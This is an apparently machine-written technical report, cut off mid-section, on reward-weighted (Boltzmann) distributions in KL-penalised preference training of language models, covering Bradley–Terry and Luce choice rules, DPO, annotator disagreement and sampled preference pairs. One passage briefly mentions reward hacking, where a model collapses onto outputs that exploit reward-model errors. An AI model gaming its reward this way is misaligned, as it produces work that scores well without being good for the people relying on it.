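# Reward-weighted sampling distributions and the preference pairs they define

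## What is a reward-weighted distribution over model outputs?

A reward-weighted distribution is a probability distribution over a language model's outputs that adjusts an existing model's probabilities according to a numerical score, the reward. Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Physicists call distributions of this form Boltzmann distributions, and the name is also used in machine learning. For language models, the distribution matters mainly as a training target, because several common training methods would produce exactly this distribution if they worked perfectly. It can also supply or justify preference pairs, in which one output ranks above another. Many training methods learn from such pairs.

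### Outputs, rewards and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. For a fixed prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete outputs y. Reinforcement learning papers call this distribution a policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) works with complete outputs throughout, which makes the mathematics easiest to follow. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually one that its developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

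A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores output y for prompt x. For a maths problem or a program that has tests, an automatic checker can supply the reward, often as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. When quality is a matter of judgement, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to supply it. People pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Their pick is called the chosen output and the other the rejected output, and training pushes the reward model to score the chosen one higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that produces a single number.

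These scores are noisy. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It matched the human label on about 73% of validation comparisons for summaries and about 70% for assistant dialogue. Some of that error probably comes from inconsistent labels, since Korbak and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

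One more definition is necessary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y~π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here E_{y~π} means the average over outputs that π generates, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and in this direction it becomes large when π puts a lot of probability on outputs that are rare under π_ref.

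### Why the objective includes a penalty

Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to maximize its average reward has a degenerate optimum, in which the model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward r captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output.

Whether that is bad depends partly on the task. Someone who wants a document summarised may care only about the best summary. Korbak and colleagues concede this, but reply that a full distribution lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's single most probable output is often poor. The first reply seems stronger, because the second is about the most probable output, which need not be the one with the highest reward.

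A more practical reason to keep the trained model close to the reference, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that without such a constraint, the trained model can collapse onto a narrow range of responses that score well because of the reward model's errors.

The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift. For each prompt, find the distribution π that maximises

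E_{y~π} [ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The temperature β > 0 is the gain in reward needed to offset one unit of divergence. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the objective and its solution have the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic checker.

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) explains that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes to the model, but also calls it a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. The discussion below assumes the objective includes the penalty.

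### Deriving the distribution

The maximiser has an exact formula, and finding it takes only a rearrangement. Fix a prompt. The KL divergence is itself an average over outputs from π, so both parts of the objective fit inside one average:

E_{y~π} [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_{y~π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

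Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E_{y~π} [ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This has almost the form of a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The catch, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of an online course on training from human feedback, spells out, is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because summed over all outputs it does not equal one. The remedy is to compute what it does sum to,

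Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

and divide by it. Z(x) is the normalising constant, also called the partition function. It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs. Dividing gives the reward-weighted distribution:

**π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)**

With π* in the denominator, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so only the divergence needs to be minimised. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

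Undoing the division and the change of sign gives an identity that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states compactly:

objective(π) = β [ log Z(x) − KL(π‖π*) ]

The best achievable value is thus β log Z(x). The identity also covers the realistic case where a neural network cannot represent π* exactly. Among the distributions the network can represent, the one that scores best on the objective has the smallest divergence KL(π‖π*). The argument requires Z(x) to be finite, which Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes is automatic when the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper bound.

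The formula is easiest to use as a ratio. For two outputs a and b to the same prompt,

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [ π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] × exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β )

The normalising constant has cancelled, leaving only the difference between the rewards. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves π* unchanged, which Rafailov and colleagues prove as a lemma. Multiplying the rewards does change π*. Matrenok and colleagues observe that reward and temperature enter only through their quotient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

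Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the updated belief. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models because maximising reward without the divergence term leads to collapse, while a related method that minimises a divergence and is not reinforcement learning gets comparable results. Both descriptions share one objective, so the derivation is the same under either. The Bayesian reading does make it easier to see that a method can fail either because π* is the wrong target, for instance when the reward is faulty, or because training does not get close to π*.

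### Four outputs

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, A to D. The reference model gives A the highest probability, but D has the highest reward. The table shows π* at three temperatures.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | π* at β = 2 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.304 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.251 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
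| D | 0.05 | 3 | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.649 |

At β = 1 the factors exp(r) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying each by its reference probability gives 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 1.00, which sum to Z ≈ 3.43. Dividing each product by Z gives the column for β = 1.

In that example, C is more probable than D under π*, although D has the higher reward. At β = 1, D's extra point of reward multiplies its odds against C by 2.72, but the reference model makes C three times as likely as D. D overtakes C once exp(1/β) exceeds 3, or when β falls below about 0.91. So ranking outputs by their probability under π* can disagree with ranking them by reward. At β = 1, someone building a preference pair from C and D would choose C if they ranked by probability and D if they ranked by reward.

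π* does not always answer D because the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. At β = 1, a model that always answered D would have a reward of 3 and a divergence of log 20 ≈ 2.996, for a total of about 0.004. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 0.75 and no divergence, for a total of 0.75. π* has an average reward of about 1.76 and a divergence of about 0.53, for a total of about 1.23, which equals log Z, as the identity requires. The objective therefore ranks always answering D below no training at all, and whether that ranking is sensible depends on how far one trusts the reward.

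### Temperature and the name Boltzmann

Ludwig Boltzmann formulated the original distribution in 1868 while studying gases, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave it its modern general form in 1902. In a system at a fixed temperature, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), with temperature expressed in units of energy. Low-energy states are more likely, and cooling the system concentrates probability on the lowest-energy ones. π* has the same form, with reward in place of negative energy and β in place of temperature, but it also includes a reference model. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) calls this model the base measure, meaning the weights that outputs have before the reward is applied. If the reference gives every output the same probability, it drops out, and Dymetman shows that π* is then the plain Boltzmann distribution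 at temperature β.

Dymetman also traces the formula to earlier work in other fields. Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 arrived at it independently in control theory, and Ziebart derived it for reinforcement learning in 2010. By this account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. This history helps explain why the distribution has so many names, including Gibbs distribution, softmax policy and tilted distribution.

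As β goes to infinity, r/β goes to zero for every output, all the factors approach 1, and π* approaches the reference model. As β goes to zero, differences in reward outweigh differences in reference probability, and the probability moves onto the output with the highest reward. In the example, D has more than 0.999 of the probability at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues treat β as reflecting how much they trust the reward model, with a small β if the model is accurate and robust and a larger one if it is not. In their experiments, they chose β by performance on validation data.

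In the low-temperature limit, outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If C also had a reward of 3, the limit would give C 0.75 and D 0.25, since the reference model makes C three times as likely as D. With a checker that awards 1 or 0, the limit is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Maximising reward with no penalty does not determine how probability is split among tied outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that any positive β gives a unique maximiser.

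Away from the limit, the reference model still strongly influences π*. An output with zero reference probability has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of a long output can be extremely small. If one output is 10^50 times less likely than another under the reference model, its reward must be about 115β higher for the two to be equally likely under π*.

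Notation varies between papers. In this report, a small β always means strong weighting towards high rewards. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so in that paper β = 0 gives the reference model and a large β gives pure reward maximisation.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Rewards connect to human choices through an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It states that a person prefers output a to output b with probability

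P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5. A gap of one point gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so in the example a person would prefer D to C about 73% of the time. A is three points below D, so a person would prefer D to A about 95% of the time. Developers usually train reward models with the same formula, adjusting the network to minimise −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over their preference pairs. This training gives the reward a definite scale, on which each additional point multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.72.

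The Bradley–Terry formula includes neither β nor the reference model. People who compare C and D judge the two texts in front of them, and the assumed probability that they prefer D doesn't depend on how rarely the reference model would have written it. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore favour D over C even when π* at β = 1 favours C over D.

The assumption is convenient but somewhat false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, lists two ways it fails. People can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another, so a single reward function may describe none of them well.

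### Too many outputs to list

Computing π* takes a few lines of arithmetic with four outputs, but it is infeasible with a real model because Z(x) is a sum over all outputs of every length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 different outputs of 100 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation even with a trained reward model, and their method, like several others, is designed so that Z(x) cancels.

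A developer can generate some outputs from the reference model, look up the probability of each, and score each with the reward. They can then compute the numerator π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) for each output, and hence the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities under π*. They can't compute any single output's probability under π* this way, because that requires Z(x).

The batch also reflects the reference model's distribution, which may be far from π*. In the example, D has a probability of 65% under π* at β = 0.5 but only 5% under the reference model. About 60% of batches of ten therefore contain no D, and from those batches the developer can't tell that the best output exists.

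## What distribution do pairwise preference labels describe?

A reward function defines two probability distributions that are easy to confuse. One is the reward-weighted distribution π*. The other is the preference distribution, which leaves out both the reference model and the temperature:

p(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′))

For any two outputs a and b, the share p(a|x) / ( p(a|x) + p(b|x) ) equals σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers a to b. The corresponding share under π* usually differs, as in the earlier example with four outputs.

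| Output | Reward | Reference probability | Preference distribution p | π* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.146 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.238 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.323 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.293 |

D has 73% of the probability that p gives to C and D together, which matches the Bradley–Terry figure. Under π*, D's share is 48%, so someone who read π* as preference probabilities would wrongly conclude that people slightly favour C.

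In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues call a model "preference matching" if its output distribution is p. They prove that the standard KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not in general produce such a model, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. One exception is when β = 1 and the reference model gives every output the same probability. They want p as the target only for prompts that have no single correct answer, such as questions of opinion. On these prompts, maximising reward alone would turn a 51% to 49% split into a model that always gives the majority answer, while the KL penalty brings in any bias the reference model already had.

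p works poorly as a distribution for generating text. When Xiao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT towards p, its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty (lower perplexity generally means more natural text). They suspect that the cause is the huge number of meaningless outputs, which the reward model may score badly. Arithmetic supports this explanation. There are roughly 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, so for all the gibberish together to be less probable than one good output, each piece would need a reward about 1,080 points lower. Human comparisons could never establish such a gap, since even at 20 points people would pick the gibberish only about once in 485 million comparisons. In π*, the reference model makes gibberish unlikely. Xiao and colleagues address the problem by applying preference matching only to text that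 resembles natural language.

### Luce's choice rule

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the annotator instead of the reward. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p over outputs and chooses by a rule from mathematical psychology, Luce's choice rule:

P(a preferred to b) = p(a) / ( p(a) + p(b) )

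Under Luce's rule, an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), where the prompt is left implicit. Substituting r = log p gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper's main theorem is a converse: if annotators follow Luce's rule, a reward that fits their labels perfectly equals log p plus a constant. Training a reward model is then a form of density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from data.

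The proof is short. Apart from a constant, the usual training loss is the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the reward model's, averaged over pairs. It reaches its minimum when the two agree on every pair, which requires

r(a) − r(b) = log p(a) − log p(b)

Rearranging gives r(a) − log p(a) = r(b) − log p(b). So r − log p is the same for every output, which means exp(r) is proportional to p.

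The theorem assumes that every possible pair has some chance of reaching the annotator. Suppose instead that annotators compare only A with B and C with D, and that a perfect fit makes B one point better than A, and D one point better than C. Adding ten points to both C and D would fit the labels just as well but change p greatly. The argument doesn't need every pair, though, because comparisons between B and C would be enough to fix the rewards of the two groups relative to each other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a guarantee limited to the pairs that occur in the data. They identify two factors that determine how many labels training needs, the connectedness of the comparisons and the size of the reward differences.

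Dumoulin and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated annotator whose preference distribution covers the numbers from −10 to 10, with a narrow peak at −2.5 that holds 40% of the probability and a wider peak at 2.5 that holds the rest. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly at random, labelled each by Luce's rule, and trained a small neural network as the reward. The learned reward, once exponentiated and rescaled, closely reproduced both peaks.

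Recovering p is much harder for text. A later experiment used the same number of pairs for sequences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the pairs covered a negligible fraction of the possible outputs. Training still changed the model's outputs substantially, and the researchers suggest that steering a model may not require recovering all of p.

### The same labels under other rules

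Luce's rule is awkward for text because it tends to predict a preference for short outputs. Token probabilities multiply, so a long output has a low probability even under a model that writes only long outputs. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities to simulate an annotator. Under Luce's rule, this annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time, whereas real preference datasets lean slightly towards longer responses. When the researchers used the average log probability per token instead of the total, the annotator preferred the shorter sentences only about 5% of the time. The distribution that Luce's rule infers from a person's choices may therefore be very different from the distribution of text that person would write.

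Both rules belong to a family in which the probability of preferring a to b is σ( Ω(a) − Ω(b) ), with

Ω(y) = f(y) log p(y) + g(y), where f(y) > 0

Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0, and the length-adjusted rule divides by the number of tokens. A second theorem shows that, for every rule in the family, the best-fitting model is exactly p if training uses the annotator's f and g to turn the language model's probabilities into predicted choices. There is no leftover constant this time, because the model's probabilities and p both sum to one.

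Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, belongs to this family. It trains the language model directly on the labels, using β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) as the reward, which corresponds to f = β and g = −β log π_ref. If annotators follow Luce's rule, DPO's optimum is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), which is π* because p is proportional to exp(r). If annotators instead follow DPO's own rule, its optimum is their preference distribution.

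The same labels can describe either distribution. Suppose annotators choose D over C 73% of the time, or at odds of 2.72 to 1. Under Luce's rule, D is 2.72 times as probable as C in the annotators' distribution. Under DPO's rule at β = 1, the odds compare the outputs' probabilities after each is divided by its reference probability, so D is only 2.72 × 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.91 times as probable as C, exactly as in π*. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that annotators might follow DPO's rule if they judge improvement relative to the base fluency of the outputs. That seems doubtful for ordinary labelling, because annotators do not see the reference probabilities.

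### Annotators who disagree

All of these rules assume that the labels come from a single p. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that, for a pool of annotators, this means each output has a fixed utility and annotators differ only through random bias with a logistic distribution. In practice, annotators often disagree in ways that are not random.

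Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot. One of them, picked at random, makes each comparison, and the dataset doesn't record which one. The simulation reuses the peaks at −2.5 (iced) and 2.5 (hot), but gives each peak to a different annotator. By their formulas, one person who liked both would choose iced coffee over lukewarm (at 0) about 98% of the time. The two annotators together choose iced 40% of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker makes 60% of the choices and nearly always takes the lukewarm cup.

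For any two temperatures between their favourites, the annotators disagree about which is better. The labels split fairly evenly, and a single reward can represent that only by giving the two temperatures similar values. The fitted model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

The same thing happened with language models. The researchers simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. A model trained on their pooled labels wrote many medium-length sentences, far more than a model trained on either annotator's labels alone. When the labels came from one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

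Fitting a mixture of two models recovered both tastes in the coffee example, even without annotator identities. But the method requires the number of groups in advance, and it failed in the language experiment. Recording who gave each label, or traits that predict annotators' views, would be more direct.

With disagreement, there may be no p that fits the labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that labels fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly only if each output can be given a positive weight so that the preference odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two outputs' weights. This can hold without an annotator, for instance when chosen and rejected outputs come independently from separate generators. If the condition fails, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from the actual preference probabilities.

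For a pool of annotators, that compromise follows a known voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that if the data cover all pairs equally and the reward can take any values, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda score, the average probability that an output beats another one drawn at random. This holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so outputs that win more often must have higher rewards. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) credits an earlier version of the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simplified one.

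The Borda ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its score is 0.7. The fitted reward therefore puts B first and predicts that people prefer B to A about 58% of the time, although only 40% do. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since B is nobody's last choice and a developer might reasonably want the output that fewest people dislike. But the fitted number can no longer be read as a preference probability. The ranking could also change with a different mix of pairs.

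### Alignment as distribution learning

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes the density-estimation reading the goal of alignment. Its complaint about earlier theory is that most guarantees show only that a method approaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, without explaining why that optimum is desirable. The paper instead posits an ideal language model, written here as π_T, and assumes that labels reveal it as follows:

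P(a preferred to b) = π_T(a)^γ / ( π_T(a)^γ + π_T(b)^γ )

The exponent γ > 0 sets how strongly differences in probability affect people's choices. With γ = 1, the choice model is Luce's rule. In terms of reward, π_T is proportional to exp(r/γ), so γ acts as a temperature. The reference model does not appear in this expression.

The paper derives three training methods from this assumption. The first trains the language model to make the observed labels as likely as possible, much as DPO does but without the reference model in the loss. The second trains a reward model, then trains the language model to reproduce the reward model's predicted preference probabilities. The third minimises KL(π‖π_T), which leads to the usual RLHF objective plus a bonus of γ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's outputs are.

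The entropy bonus addresses a dilemma in the usual objective: a fixed β ties the trained model to the reference however many labels arrive, but shrinking β to zero brings back the collapse onto the highest-reward output. With the bonus, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) × exp( r(y)/(β+γ) )

and it approaches π_T as β goes to zero. For the four outputs with β = γ = 0.5, D gets 0.47 and C gets 0.30, whereas π* at β = 1 puts C ahead.

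For all three methods, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the divergence KL(π_T‖π) between the ideal and the trained model falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of labels. The proofs set β to zero and require π_T to be among a finite set of candidate models, rewards to have bounded size, and the labelled outputs to cover what π_T would write. For the first method, the bound is proportional to

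(C/γ²) × ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidate models, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C grows as coverage gets worse. The hidden constant can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, so the bound may be very loose in practice.

The bound for the entropy method can be smaller because coverage affects only the reward model, which may be easier to learn. The paper presents this as an explanation of why RLHF tends to outperform DPO. This is plausible, but a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error.

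In summarisation tests, GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 59.0% of the time when the model was trained with the first method, and 55.6% when it was trained with DPO. The entropy method scored 84.0%, against 82.0% for RLHF. These results show that the methods are competitive, but they are weak evidence for the assumption about annotators, because the first method also had an explicit KL penalty that DPO lacks, and win rates measure the quality of summaries, not closeness to π_T.

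### Recovering a density from winners and losers

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study experts' beliefs instead of tastes. An expert may be able to say which of two settings of a machine-learning algorithm is more likely to work well without being able to state a probability. The method assumes that the expert compares log p(a) with log p(b) after adding random noise of a known type and scale s to each. With the noise that corresponds to Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing a over b are ( p(a)/p(b) )^(1/s), so 1/s corresponds to γ.

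The chosen outputs follow a distribution that differs from the preference distribution p and also depends on how the pairs were drawn. In the four-output example, D has 64% of the probability under p, but it makes up only 9% of the chosen outputs if both members of each pair are drawn independently from the reference model, and 38% if they are drawn uniformly.

Mikkola and colleagues found an exact way to correct for this. When the pairs come from a uniform distribution, an item's density among the winners depends only on p at that point and rises with it. The slopes of the two log densities therefore point in the same direction everywhere and differ only by a positive factor:

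∇ log p(x) = τ(x) ∇ log p_w(x)

Here p_w is the density of winners and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The method learns the gradient of log p_w with a diffusion model, a kind of network common in image generation. It estimates τ by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons, then draws samples by following the corrected gradient with added noise. If the pairs are not uniform, a change of coordinates makes them uniform.

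With 1,000 comparisons per dimension, the method had a lower average Wasserstein error (a measure of the distance between distributions) than an earlier method on all eight test distributions, which had between 2 and 16 dimensions. The error was much lower in two dimensions (0.37 versus 1.37 on one test) but only slightly lower in sixteen (5.00 versus 5.50). Assuming the wrong noise scale increased the error moderately. When the true scale was 5 instead of the assumed 0.78, errors on three two-dimensional tests rose from 0.37 to 0.60, from 0.44 to 0.50 and from 0.39 to 0.45. Language model outputs are discrete and lack the gradient the method needs, so it does not apply directly to text.

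The approaches differ mainly in the link they assume between p and a choice. The table applies each rule to the same labels, the ones people would give if the four outputs had rewards of 0 to 3.

| Assumed rule | Odds of choosing a over b | Inferred p(C) | Inferred p(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule (Dumoulin and colleagues) | p(a)/p(b) | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| DPO's rule, β = 1 (Dumoulin and colleagues) | [p(a)/π_ref(a)] / [p(b)/π_ref(b)] | 0.323 | 0.293 |
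| Ideal model, γ = 0.5 (*Beyond RLHF*) | (p(a)/p(b))^0.5 | 0.117 | 0.865 |
| Noisy expert, s = 0.78 (Mikkola and colleagues) | (p(a)/p(b))^(1/0.78) | 0.260 | 0.567 |

All the rows fit the labels equally well, including the 73% preference for D over C, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which rule is right. Dumoulin and colleagues advise developers to choose a rule based on findings from mathematical psychology or on what they know about how their annotators behave.

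## Can sampling alone produce an ordered pair, without a judge?

Sampling alone can produce an ordered pair if the chosen and rejected outputs come from different distributions. Suppose a developer draws one output for a prompt from a distribution P and labels it chosen, then independently draws another from a distribution Q and labels it rejected, without comparing the two. The labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward that depends only on P and Q. However, something has to make P better than Q in the way the developer wants.

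### How the source of an output becomes a label

Consider all the pairs that contain two particular outputs, a and b. Such a pair arises with probability P(a)Q(b) with a as the chosen output, and with probability P(b)Q(a) with b as the chosen output. Within these pairs, the chance that a is the chosen one is therefore

P(a)Q(b) / ( P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a) ) = σ( log[P(a)/Q(a)] − log[P(b)/Q(b)] )

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(a)Q(b) gives the right-hand side. Here log(P/Q) takes the place of the reward. It is high for outputs that P produces more often than Q does, even if both rarely produce them. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) build a family of DPO-like losses on this kind of ratio and note that the ratio identifies the target distribution without a reward model or a partition function.

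Now let P be π* and Q be π_ref. The formula for π* gives log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z(x). Both outputs answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels, and the chance that a is the chosen one becomes

σ( (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β )

The four-output example confirms this. At β = 1, the developer draws D as chosen and C as rejected with probability 0.293 × 0.15 ≈ 0.044, and the reverse with probability 0.323 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016. D is therefore chosen in 73% of the pairs that contain both, the same share as for a Bradley–Terry annotator. At β = 0.5, the share rises to 88%, because π* then weights high rewards more strongly than people do.

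At β = 1, about 17% of the pairs with two different outputs are in the wrong order, with the lower-reward output as the chosen one. These reversals are useful because the size of the reward gap can be inferred from their frequency. A judge who always picked the higher-reward output would put D above C every time, which would give the order but not the size of the gap.

If both outputs come from π*, then P/Q equals 1 for every output, so the identity gives 0.5. C and D appear together in about 19% of draws at β = 1, but each is equally likely to come first. The developer then needs a judge, such as a person, a reward model or an automatic checker, to put them in order.

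### Where the judgement goes

Drawing from π* requires a reward, so whoever supplied the reward has already done the judging. The sampler uses that reward to produce the chosen output, so no separate comparison is needed afterwards.

A developer could instead use a P that doesn't depend on a reward, such as answers by experts or a stronger model, with their own model as Q. This avoids a judge, but log(P/Q) then reflects every difference between the sources, including ones unrelated to quality, whereas π* and π_ref differ only because of the reward. If the experts open with a greeting ten times as often as the model does, a greeting adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 points of reward, other things being equal.

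The identity also describes what training would learn from unlimited data. In real text, almost every output appears only once, as either chosen or rejected. A large enough network could memorise which outputs were chosen and drive their predicted advantage towards infinity, so learning the ratio depends on generalising from similar outputs.

There is a further trap in the scale. DPO multiplies its log ratio by a coefficient that papers also call β, but which need not equal the temperature of π*. Call the coefficient b. On ordered pairs from P and Q, a perfect fit requires b log(π/π_ref) to equal log(P/Q) plus a constant, so the trained model is

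π ∝ π_ref × (P/Q)^(1/b)

With P = π* and Q = π_ref, this equals π* only if b = 1. The usual derivation of DPO sets b = β, but it assumes annotators who prefer a to b with log odds r(a) − r(b), and the log odds in these sampled pairs are 1/β times as large. Training on them with b = β therefore divides the reward by β twice, giving π_ref × exp(r/β²). For a target with β = 0.1, the model's effective temperature would be 0.01.

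### The Differential Information Distribution

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, use the identity to ask which pairs would make DPO recover a given target. They start from Bayes' rule. Imagine a property X that an output may have, such as being safe, and suppose that the chance of having it depends only on the text and not on the model that wrote it. If conditioning the reference model on X turns it into π*, then X is the information that separates the two models. Won and colleagues define the Differential Information Distribution as the distribution of outputs given X, starting from equal weights on all outputs, and prove that it is the normalised ratio

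q(y) = ( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) / Σ_y′ ( π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) )

Such an X exists if the ratio has a maximum. In the example at β = 1, the probability of having the property could be just under 1 for output D, 0.37 for C, 0.14 for B and 0.05 for A. If we sample from the reference model and keep only the outputs that have the property, we are doing rejection sampling from π*.

For a reward-weighted target, q is proportional to exp(r/β), so q^β is the preference distribution p from the previous section. At β = 1, q and p are identical. The new name therefore refers to p here, but the definition also applies to targets that weren't built from a reward.

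The paper's main setting differs from drawing chosen outputs from π*. It assumes that they come from π_ref, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen outputs before running DPO. The rejected outputs come from a third distribution, π_l. The pairs encode the information needed to reach π* if, for every output,

log( π_ref/π_l ) = b log( π*/π_ref ) + constant

The rejected source must fall below the reference in the same pattern as the target rises above it. Won and colleagues prove that, under this condition, b log(π/π_ref) is the only form of reward, apart from a constant, with which preference training recovers π*.

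The condition makes the labels' log odds equal to differences in b log(π*/π_ref), which makes the uniqueness less surprising. This result is another example of Dumoulin and colleagues' point that the training formula should match the rule that produced the labels.

The paper also argues that the condition follows from a common goal of preference training, which is to widen the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. The proof treats two reward functions as nearly the same if both predict every label with near certainty, and this step looks wrong. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 and rewards of 0, 10 and 100 both predict every comparison among three outputs with more than 99.99% confidence, but no combination of rescaling and shifting turns one set into the other.

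### The ideal source of rejected outputs

Rearranging the condition gives a formula for the rejected source:

π_l ∝ π_ref × ( π_ref/π* )^b

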